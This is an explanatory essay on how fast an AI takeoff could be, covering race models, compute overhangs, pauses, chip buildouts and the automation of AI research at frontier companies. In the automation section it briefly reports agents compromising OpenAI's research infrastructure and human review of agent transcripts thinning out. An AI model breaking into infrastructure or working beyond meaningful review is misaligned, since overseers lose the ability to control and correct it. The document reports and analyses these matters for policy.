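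More danger encourages caution in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a leading firm can reduce the danger by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up. More danger does not encourage caution in the suicide region because, as in the AGI example above, a firm that stays out leaves the danger unchanged. A developer's willingness to slow down therefore depends partly on whether it believes that doing so would make anyone safer.

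Pacing agreements are easier to begin early, because once capabilities are far enough above the safety threshold, firms would lose so much growth by waiting for safety to catch up that they race instead. Agreements are also harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. If the threshold rises at half of full speed, a company that races in secret for six months gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before its rival can react. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the lag between building a system and revealing it is short enough. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten this lag.

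This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases danger, because their teams learn something different: who is strong and who is weak, before a single irreversible choice. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that learn whether a rival is keeping its side of a bargain and can still respond. Even this kind of information has mixed effects. Each firm can stop permanently but is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If the firms have little trust in each other, they race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, detecting a stop faster can initially make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped.

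### The price of a month

Estimating the length of takeoff from these incentives requires numbers for the prize, the danger and the technology, and Gan supplies illustrative ones. Companies in his model choose a constant research share, and a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all the companies. Slower development gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also leaves the world exposed to existing systems for longer.

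Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay. He measures it in cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over all of takeoff. A value of 1% means the extra month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by about one percentage point when that probability is small.

A racing company accepts the month only if its value is at least

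*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much companies prefer to get money a month sooner. The prize for commercial leadership is a fraction *π* of the industry's value, and *κ* measures how much arriving early improves a company's odds of winning it. With three companies, the terms are 0.25% a month for discounting, 0.50% for danger that falls on the other companies, and 7.5% for the contest for leadership, for a total of about 8.3%.

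A company that finishes a month earlier gains 0.25% from discounting and about 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize, but it counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. It would therefore rather wait only if the total added danger reached three times 2.75%, or about 8.25%. If the companies instead set one research share for all of them to maximize their combined value, they would count all the danger, and none would gain an advantage from speed. They would then accept a month of delay to reduce the danger by only 0.25%, one thirty-third of the reduction a racing company demands.

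Gan's figures for takeoff follow from these conditions.

| Situation | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies, no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

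Removing the contest adds 37 months to takeoff. The contest and the danger that companies leave uncounted multiply each other's effects, so the share attributed to each depends on which is removed first. If the contest continues but each company has to count all the danger its own research adds, Gan finds that the research share falls to 3.1%. The arrival formula in the previous section then gives a takeoff of about 37 months, 19 more than in the race. Measured by the probability of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, 39% if it is removed second, and 65% on average.

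Safety rules that don't limit speed can shorten takeoff. When Gan raises the share of compute that every company must spend on safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe in the race falls from 75% to 54%. The companies respond to the lower danger by raising their research share to 75%, so takeoff would last a little under 16 months by the same formula. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

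### What the figures depend on

Gan takes the 18-month length of the race and the 75% probability of catastrophe as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and he assumes a research share of 50%. He then chooses *κ* so that three companies would race at that share. The 7.5% for the contest is what remains after discounting and uncounted danger account for 0.75%, so it doesn't measure how strongly AI companies want to be first.

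The odds implied by the fitted contest are not absurd. A year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, and a company one year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time. But the length of takeoff depends heavily on how sensitive the contest is to arrival dates. If it were half as sensitive, the three-company takeoff would last 29.4 months. If it were twice as sensitive, takeoff would last 14.6 months, because the companies would put as much compute into research as the model allows.

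The effect of competition also depends on the assumed danger of a full-speed takeoff. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25% and refits the model, a racing company accepts a month of delay in return for 1.7% instead of 8.3%. The contest's average share of the gap in catastrophe probability falls from 65% to 44%. The common rule would then give a takeoff of about 48 months instead of 69, according to the arrival formula. If the probability is below about 12%, discounting and uncounted danger are enough to push companies past a 50% research share without any prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe are 5 to 10%, although these are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff. If the companies share these estimates, they could race mainly because most of the harm would fall on others.

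The fit also fails when takeoff at a 50% research share would last less than about 13 months, because no value of *κ* then makes 50% a stable choice. Gan spreads the same 75% danger over fewer months, so each month spent at a given capability is more dangerous and finishing sooner avoids more of that exposure. If *κ* stays at its original value, competition in this model exaggerates differences in the technology, making short takeoffs shorter and long ones longer. Companies facing a 9-month takeoff raise their research share to 95% and finish in 7 months, while those facing a 36-month takeoff lower it to 33% and take about 39 months.

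All of these results assume that safety knowledge builds up with time. If it didn't, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and companies wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Someone who thinks safety researchers will learn little until the most capable systems exist should therefore put much less weight on the 69 months. The common rule also isn't a social optimum, because it maximizes the companies' combined value and leaves out both the benefits to their customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

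### Whether more competitors make the race faster

In the models, developers with a rival generally take more risks or go faster than they would if they decided together, unless the danger is great enough to make restraint self-sustaining. The models give different results for what happens as the number of rivals grows.

| Model | Effect of more competitors |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | More danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal |
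| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More speed and more danger |
| Gan, total danger held fixed | Each company races harder |
| Gan, danger per company held fixed | Pressure to race is highest with three companies, in the main example |

The exception in the top row matters little in practice. At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give five teams a lower risk of disaster than two only when *μ* is above about 3.8, and by that point the risk is already down to about 5%.

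Polborn (2025) dissents more strongly in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In his model, developers choose how tightly to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make a technology more competitive, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted version. Polborn finds that having two developers is the worst case. A single developer is safer, and adding competitors beyond two reduces recklessness.

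With more developers, a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to change who wins. The benefit of loosening is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten. The fear of catastrophe shrinks more slowly, because a catastrophe would still destroy each developer, however small its chance of winning. Under Polborn's condition for a stable level of restrictions, two developers are more reckless than three only if the most reckless developer values victory less than it fears catastrophe. If it values victory more, three are more reckless than two.

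Gan's two rows differ in how they count the danger from an added company. In his main version, adding a company leaves the industry's total danger unchanged at any given research share, so each company is responsible for a smaller part of it. The reduction in danger that a company requires to accept a month of delay rises from 5.0% with two companies to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. If each new company instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, each company's responsibility no longer shrinks as others join, and the pressure to race peaks at three companies. Total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because more companies are developing dangerous systems.

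These results give only limited support for merging AI companies to slow takeoff. Gan gives every company the same compute regardless of how many rivals it has, so his two-company race leaves out the extra chips a merged company would have and the extra speed they would make possible. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold total resources fixed and still find that fewer firms means less speed. The effect would also depend on which companies merge. On Armstrong and colleagues' account, a merger between the two front-runners could leave a leader with room for precautions, while a merger between the second and third companies might create a closer rival.

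### What the companies' behavior shows

AI executives have described their own position in terms similar to these models. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. In September 2026 Amodei publicly called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and the heads of several rival companies supported him.

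These statements are decent evidence that AI company leaders believe they are in a race and would prefer to move more slowly. They fit the middle case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which both firms prefer pacing but neither wants to pace alone. The statements are much weaker evidence that rivalry determines how fast the companies go. An executive who wanted to move quickly for other reasons could also blame competitors, and it is easy to promise a pause on a condition that nobody expects to be met.

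Spending may also reflect customer demand as well as competition. Even a company with no rivals would buy more chips if its customers wanted more AI. UChicago Harris notes that some AI leaders have called for stronger regulation while investing billions of dollars in development. Bueno de Mesquita argues that firms may want common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. But critics of government intervention warn that it could mainly protect established firms from competition.

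Individual decisions would provide better evidence. If, after a rival's announcement, a company shortened its safety tests or launched earlier than its previous plans showed, rivalry would be a likely cause. Two launches close together would be much weaker evidence, since both companies might have received new chips at the same time.

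## Compute buildouts and the compute overhang

Racing developers buy chips, and the number they have when takeoff begins affects how long takeoff lasts. A compute overhang exists when more compute is available than current systems use, which leaves room to raise capability quickly. People use the term for two situations that call for different policies.

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, but a rule limits its training runs to 10,000. If the rule ends, the developer can soon train with ten times as much compute. This is a training overhang. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), a post for AI Impacts, uses the term mainly in this sense.

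Now suppose there is no rule and all 100,000 chips are busy, but researchers discover software that runs the same AI on a tenth of the hardware. The developer then has a software overhang, because it can run ten times as many AI researchers on the chips it already owns.

Larger training runs would use up a training overhang, so people who worry about that overhang have a reason to let developers keep training. Larger runs would do little about a software overhang, because the same chips could later run better software. Having fewer chips would shrink both overhangs. People can therefore cite "the overhang" as a reason either to build AI sooner or to build fewer data centers.

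### Building AI sooner to make takeoff slower

The best-known argument for building sooner comes from OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in February 2023. The LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* reproduces the passage. Many people at OpenAI, Altman wrote, thought that the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. They expected short timelines to make coordination easier and to make takeoff slower "due to less of a compute overhang." The argument about takeoff speed needs five premises:

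1. The world's stock of chips keeps growing whether or not anyone builds AGI soon.
2. If AGI arrives earlier, fewer chips are available to it.
3. With fewer chips, AI improves more slowly from then on.
4. Developers can bring AGI forward without bringing the chips forward too.
5. Extra time during takeoff is worth more than the time lost before it.

Gan's arrival formula gives a rough idea of how much the fourth premise matters. If better software brings the Automated Coder forward by a year while the stock of chips grows on its old schedule, then at Gan's growth rate takeoff starts with a quarter as many chips and lasts 26.6 months instead of 18. It ends 3.4 months sooner than it would have, but people get 8.6 more months with systems between the two milestones.

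If the developer instead reaches the Automated Coder a year early by buying its chips a year early, it starts takeoff with as many chips as it would have had starting a year later, so takeoff still lasts 18 months and ends a year sooner. OpenAI's argument therefore supports faster software research much better than faster spending on chips.

The fifth premise is about values and safety research as well as speed. Hadshar and Lintz, in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, acknowledge that a slower takeoff must add enough safety to outweigh the disadvantages of an earlier one. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against accepting an earlier takeoff in exchange for a slower one, on the grounds that researchers are too far from solving alignment.

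OpenAI wrote in the same document that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures, and that the most advanced projects might at some point have to limit the growth of compute used for new models. It also expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly, even if the early ones were slow.

### Altman's chip plans

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks with investors, including the United Arab Emirates, to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Critics pointed out that more chips would mean a larger overhang and, by OpenAI's own reasoning, a faster takeoff. The plan also conflicts with the premise that developers can bring AGI forward without speeding up chip production too.

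Altman's defenders replied that developers would use the new chips as soon as factories made them. They would learn from each somewhat larger system, and no stock of idle chips would build up for them to use suddenly after a breakthrough. This is a fair answer to worries about a training overhang, but it does not address a software overhang, since a data center that serves customers today can run AI researchers once suitable software exists.

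Another reply was that the new chips would be specialized for current kinds of models, so a very different and more dangerous system might not run on them. But chip factories can make whichever chips are in demand, and new factories for specialized chips would free older ones to make general-purpose chips. Takeoff also might not need a very different system. If improved versions of current models can automate AI research, they will run well on specialized chips.

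Some defenders also doubted that Altman would raise the money, or thought that other investors would build the factories anyway. Either would limit his personal influence on takeoff but not change the effect of the chips, so the critics have the stronger argument.

The dispute also shows why "sooner is slower" cannot be a general rule. A delay changes the speed of takeoff only if some inputs keep growing while others stand still. If everyone on Earth hibernated for twenty years and then carried on, takeoff would happen later but at the same speed.

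### Whether a pause makes later progress faster

A pause in training could have this uneven effect because chip factories would keep running. According to Stein-Perlman, a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if developers can then catch up to where they would have been without it.

Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of how AI development catches up after a pause. In one, capability follows an underlying curve, and developers return to it as soon as the pause ends, so the pause causes no lasting delay. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays everything afterwards by a year. He thinks the truth is somewhere between them but does not know where.

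*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches an intermediate result. It uses a formula to calculate how quickly a developer could complete the whole takeoff period after a pause in which its compute kept doubling every six months. The table applies Gan's figures to a pause just before the Automated Coder and adds two cases from the same formula.

| Pause before takeoff | Length of takeoff afterwards | Delay to the end of takeoff |
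|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 12 months, compute quadruples meanwhile | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months, compute grows 16-fold meanwhile | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 12 months, compute only doubles meanwhile | 14.4 months | 8.4 months |
| 12 months, compute stays constant meanwhile | 18 months | 12 months |

A one-year pause with uninterrupted chip growth delays the end of takeoff by less than half a year and shortens takeoff by almost seven months. The second half of the capability scale takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9. If the pause came just after the Automated Coder, takeoff would last 23.2 months including the paused year, but only 11.2 months without it.

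These results probably overstate the rebound, because Gan assumes that a pause has no effect on the growth of compute. AI developers are major customers for chips, so a pause would reduce the incentive to design better ones, expand factories and build power supplies. Fewer people might enter the field. Stein-Perlman adds that developers learn by training successively larger models. A developer would do better at a training run of 10²⁸ operations if it had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. During a pause, developers would also lose revenue, investment and the help of better AI in their research.

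But a realistic pause might cover only the largest training runs. Customers would keep using existing models, chipmakers would keep selling chips, and researchers would keep improving software. In one calculation from the online debate, a dollar buys 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause, software has improved by the same factor, and developers are willing to spend eight times as much on a single run. Multiplying the three gives a factor of about 32,000. This assumes that every input grows as if there were no pause and that developers can use all the growth at once. Neither is likely, but even a thousandth of that factor would allow a 32-fold jump.

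How long developers take to use an overhang also matters. Safety researchers would lose time with advanced systems only if the rush after a pause were shorter than the takeoff it replaced. If both would last two years, the researchers would lose none. A pause also has a direct benefit if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* raises a different concern, about pausing software research. In this model, takeoff begins when investment, hardware and software together reach a fixed level of capability. If a pause slows software progress, investment and hardware must contribute more before takeoff starts. Takeoff then begins with more easy software improvements left to find and larger computers for AI researchers to use in finding them.

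Faster investment has the same effect in the model. When developers use up their room to raise spending three times as fast before takeoff, the peak speed rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. Most of the increase comes from the fact that a computer built for a larger training run can run more AI researchers afterwards. Without that effect, the peak rises only from 25.5 to 28. If developers would have reached maximum spending before takeoff anyway, investing earlier doesn't change the peak.

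The author chose several parameters arbitrarily and presents the numbers as illustrations. The speeds are far too high to take literally, and they measure takeoff at its fastest moment, not how long it lasts. A commenter on the post objects that the model treats the room for higher spending as fixed, although that room grows as the world makes more AI chips. Spending more today could therefore use up some of an overhang that would otherwise grow. Still, in the model, the effect of a pause depends on what is paused. Pausing software research while chips accumulate makes takeoff faster. By the same logic, limiting investment while software research continues would make takeoff slower, provided the limit was still in place when takeoff began.

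A regulator could also prevent the rush at the end of a pause. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that a developer whose compute has quadrupled during a year's pause can repeat its original path by using one eighth of its compute for research instead of one half. Takeoff then lasts the full 18 months, a year late, and the remaining chips can do safety research or serve customers. Stein-Perlman similarly suggests that governments plan what comes after a ceiling on training compute, for example by raising it gradually. But a government willing to impose a pause might not be willing or able to enforce a gradual restart.

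### Overhangs in other technologies

If pauses usually caused rapid catch-up, the history of technology should contain examples, but Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts found no good example in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* He was looking for a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then faster progress because the technology's inputs had improved during the pause. He looked at several hundred graphs in total, from 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, most of which track cost and production, and 21 case studies of technological progress.

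The closest case was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not readily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record then rose very quickly for two years. It did not quite return to the old trend, and another pause followed. Few people put much money into the record, so developers of a more valuable technology might have adopted jet engines sooner.

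Optical fiber fits the expected shape better, since its capacity rose steadily, stalled and then caught up. But it stalled because the next generation of cables needed three technical changes at once, not because anyone stopped the research. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them.

Heninger also considered Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved. He could not find data on production costs, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Participants in a LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* considered interwar navies. The US navy may have followed a somewhat similar pattern, but the other great powers' navies did not,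 and a navy's size depends heavily on the international situation.

Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Biologists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for instance, and replaced the ban with strict guidelines after the Asilomar conference in 1975. Bans also drive away investors and researchers, who may not return. And if the paused technology accounted for much of the demand for an input, that input improves more slowly.

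Heninger concludes that after a ban AI would more likely resume progress at a similar or slower rate than leap ahead, though he still considers an overhang plausible. This is useful evidence against treating a rebound as the default, but it is less useful for a pause that covers only training runs. AI chips might keep improving during such a pause because customers would still want to use existing models, just as jet engines kept improving because air forces and airlines wanted them. A reader of the AI Impacts blog raised a related objection that the bottleneck for many technologies is research into the technology itself, whereas for AI it might be compute, which would keep getting cheaper. Also, none of Heninger's cases involves a technology that does its own research.

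### What freezing the stock of chips would do

A government could restrict chips instead of training runs. The 18-month takeoff in Gan's reference case depends on the developer's compute growing eightfold along the way. Without growth, the initial stock would have to do the same total amount of research, which would take

(12/ln 2) × (2^(18/12) − 1) ≈ 31.7 months.

Halving the research share then multiplies this by √2, to 44.8 months. Freezing the stock alone adds 13.7 months and halving the share alone adds 4.1, but doing both adds 26.8, because no new chips arrive to make up for the cut.

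This comparison keeps the technology the same. A developer could finish in 18 months without new chips only if the technology were easier, and halving its research share would then add less time.

The date of the freeze matters a great deal.

| Growth in compute | Takeoff with 50% in research | Takeoff with 25% in research |
|---|---|---|
| Continues throughout | 18.0 months | 22.1 months |
| Stops after 12 months | 19.2 months | 25.7 months |
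| Stops after 6 months | 23.3 months | 32.6 months |
| Stops at the start | 31.7 months | 44.8 months |

A freeze at the start also adds time where the systems are most capable, lengthening the second half of the capability scale from 2.9 months to 7.6. If the government waits until the halfway point, after about 15 months, the freeze adds only about eight days, because the developer by then has nearly six times its original compute.

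The 31.7-month figure depends on how fast compute would otherwise have grown and how strongly research progress depends on compute. If compute would have doubled once a year instead of twice, an 18-month takeoff would involve less research, and a freeze at the start would stretch it to 23.6 months. With Gan's growth rate but the weaker dependence on compute suggested by the *AI 2027* interviews, the figure is about 23 months. Either way, a freeze would still add five months or more.

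A limit on training runs lets chips accumulate, so the possible rush when it ends gets larger the longer it lasts. A limit on chips prevents that accumulation, though engineers could still improve chip designs and researchers could still improve software. Developers could use their existing chips as soon as a limit on training runs ended, whereas after a limit on chips, new ones would first have to be made and installed. The backfire model's author estimates that building a new supercomputer takes about 15 months.

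### The buildout in 2026

Companies are adding chips very quickly. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

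Gan assumes that a developer's total compute doubles every six months, which is less clear. Gan cites Sevilla and colleagues' (2022) estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about that often since the early 2010s. But training compute can grow faster than the stock of chips, because developers can devote a larger share of their chips to one run or let it run longer. If spending on chips rises by 77% a year, each dollar must buy about 2.3 times as much compute as the year before for annual purchases to quadruple. A leading developer could expand its compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the chips, but not indefinitely.

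Physical supply also limits how fast compute can grow. AI chips need electricity and high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory placed next to the processor, and new power plants and memory factories take years to build. If Gan's technology stayed the same, slowing the growth of compute to one doubling a year would lengthen takeoff from 18 to 22.5 months. Shortages before takeoff would also slow it, because developers would start with fewer chips. But if chips were sitting in warehouses waiting for power, a sudden increase in the power supply would bring them all into use at once.

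The stock of chips that exists when AI starts to automate research may matter more than the chips that arrive later. In Gan's formula, doubling that initial stock shortens takeoff from 18 to 14.4 months. Davidson and Houlden's estimates of a software-driven takeoff assume no new chips, so halting chip production at that point would not change them.

Chips that serve customers are part of this stock. At full speed, Gan's developers use 45% of their compute for customers, and cloud companies own many more chips that a developer could rent or buy. If a government waits for the Automated Coder before it restricts chip production, most of the relevant hardware will already be installed, and the government would have to limit how much of it developers use for AI research.

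## Automating AI research as a decision of the developers

Chips speed up AI progress when developers use them for research, and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) now do a growing part of that research. How much this shortens takeoff depends partly on how many of its chips each company chooses to use to run agents for its own researchers, and on when it chooses to start. A company that uses each new model for research three months before releasing it gains three months of better research labor with every generation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, states that AI companies now acknowledge that the agents they run internally are the real frontier of AI capabilities.

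The company also divides its AI labor between making models more capable and making them safer, and decides whether to reserve any of the research for people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between research that AI could do and research that it actually does. Research is automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers can at the same cost. Even then, regulation or slow adoption could keep people doing the research.

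### What the companies report

OpenAI has set dates for automating its research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in October 2025 Sam Altman predicted that the company would have AI working at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and a stronger system able to act as a researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

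Until June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and Pistillo and colleagues give a figure of 5.7 for November. These figures measure running time, not how many people the agents could replace. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

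Anthropic published its own measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level request under human supervision. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

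According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anthropic's own models therefore made the ratings, and the 26% figure depends heavily on where they drew the line between "collaborates" and "leads". At least 64% of the work was at AL3, just below that line, so a slightly more generous rater could have reported a much higher figure.

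Anthropic also reported that in one week in July, 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research that AI carried out, the share was 12%. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, the company cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much compute as training frontier models. Under Gan's square-root assumption, moving compute to raise the safety share from 6% to 25% would slow capability research by only about 11%.

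### How much faster progress has become

AI can do much more of the work without speeding up research proportionally. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight for coding and running experiments and two for judging the results. If agents do the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 weeks, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if they did the first part instantly, the two weeks of judging would remain. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports hitting it as human code review became a bottleneck. Sarma and colleagues add that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its current pace.

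The evidence on the pace of AI progress is mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November, METR had concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI systems inside the company were probably contributing. Anthropic has also said that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". METR's finding is stronger evidence because it comes from outside the company, but it covers only one kind of task and doesn't attribute the whole increase to AI.

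Broader measures give less evidence of a speedup. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarking had found no recent speedup in general capabilities, although Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, but OpenAI says that success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI's figures come from an AI classifier and leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. If they give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate could stay level even though the agents are becoming more useful.

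Cunningham and colleagues suggest how there could be a doubling on well-specified tasks but little change elsewhere. AI may improve quickly at "narrow" skills, such as optimizing algorithms, where a computer can check the answer. The research loop requires only those skills, so it could speed up without similar gains in the "broad" skills that most of the economy uses.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

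Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the stock of chips stopped growing. Their condition multiplies the effects around the loop:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research corresponds to the returns parameter *r* discussed earlier. They set it to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and put the effect of algorithmic efficiency on the index at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

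The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which would then double efficiency again. Each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, though the gain has recently been rising. At 9%, 4.5 points raise research effort by only about 50%.

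A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. Suppose a company hires enough people to raise its research effort by 10%. Efficiency eventually rises by about 10%. The better AI then adds 5.9% to research effort, the improvement from that adds another 3.4%, and so on. By these figures, the rounds add up to about 24%.

Different inputs can reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, covering every stage of development, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If the other values stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% gain would exceed it. But if research effort has recently been growing ninefold a year because companies run many more agents, while efficiency still triples each year, the threshold rises to about 31%.

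The 9% figure is also uncertain because it comes from reports of how much more productive AI makes engineers. These range from 1.4–2 times in a METR survey of technical workers to about 4 times at Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It cited the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier research showing that people find it hard to estimate such productivity effects. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

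Spending data could provide a check, but no AI company has published the share of its research spending that goes to running AI researchers. In one version of the model, the effect of capability on research effort equals this share multiplied by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3. If the number is 0.3, the loop would sustain itself once the share reached about half, but if it is 0.15, even spending the whole budget on AI researchers would not be quite enough. This method assumes that companies spend money where it helps most, so a high share would suggest that AI labor is useful. Spending more on agents that don't help would raise the share without strengthening the loop.

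### Whether anybody decides

AI research may seem to become automated without anyone deciding that it should. One engineer asks an agent to fix a bug, another has an agent watch an experiment overnight, and after thousands of such choices AI does most of the work. Some of OpenAI's evidence fits this description. At the start of 2026, its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Fewer researchers came to the office hours where colleagues helped troubleshoot experiments, and one team stopped holding these sessions.

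But all of these agents run on chips, and a company's leadership decides how to divide those chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since the share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. Individual researchers created the demand, but they couldn't have moved that much compute unless the company let them. OpenAI can also restrict use centrally. After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training.

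Controlling one use of compute is easier than controlling the total that goes into research. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work with Astra, its newest model, to more secure research environments because of its possible cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction may still have slowed research, since weaker models are less useful, but it freed hardly any chips for use outside the research program.

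The objection also applies to how much work people delegate within a fixed budget. As models improve, the same chips do more of the research, so automation can increase without any new decision about compute. Automating each step that people still do also saves a larger share of the project's time, which a company with close rivals will find hard to refuse. In the ten-week project, halving the time for judgment saves 10% of the total at first, but 36% after agents have sped up the coding.

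Human review can disappear in the same gradual way. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and Mint reports that about 50 of them reach a person. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the volume of AI work pushes reviewers either to approve it without real scrutiny or to pass the reviewing to more agents. They want companies to list the decisions they reserve for people, such as approving large training runs, and to disclose how much compute agents can allocate on their own. A company that did both would have to decide openly before letting agents make more of these decisions or allocate more compute.

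### Keeping the option to pace

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, bases its proposals on how compute and staff are allocated. Its report *Preparing for AI research automation* (2026) assesses the July 2026 employees' statement on pacing and finds empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation. In one open-ended safety research project, for example, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. The institute considers it much less clear how much automation will accelerate AI capabilities or how serious the risks would be.

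The institute therefore recommends preparing to pace AI research, but not pacing it yet. Under its plan, government and industry would define in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and at what level. If a company crossed such a threshold, it would have incentives to move compute and researchers toward serving customers, developing new applications, researching safety or making society more resilient. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. The aim is to keep jumps like the one in cyber capabilities that came with Claude Mythos from happening every day or week.

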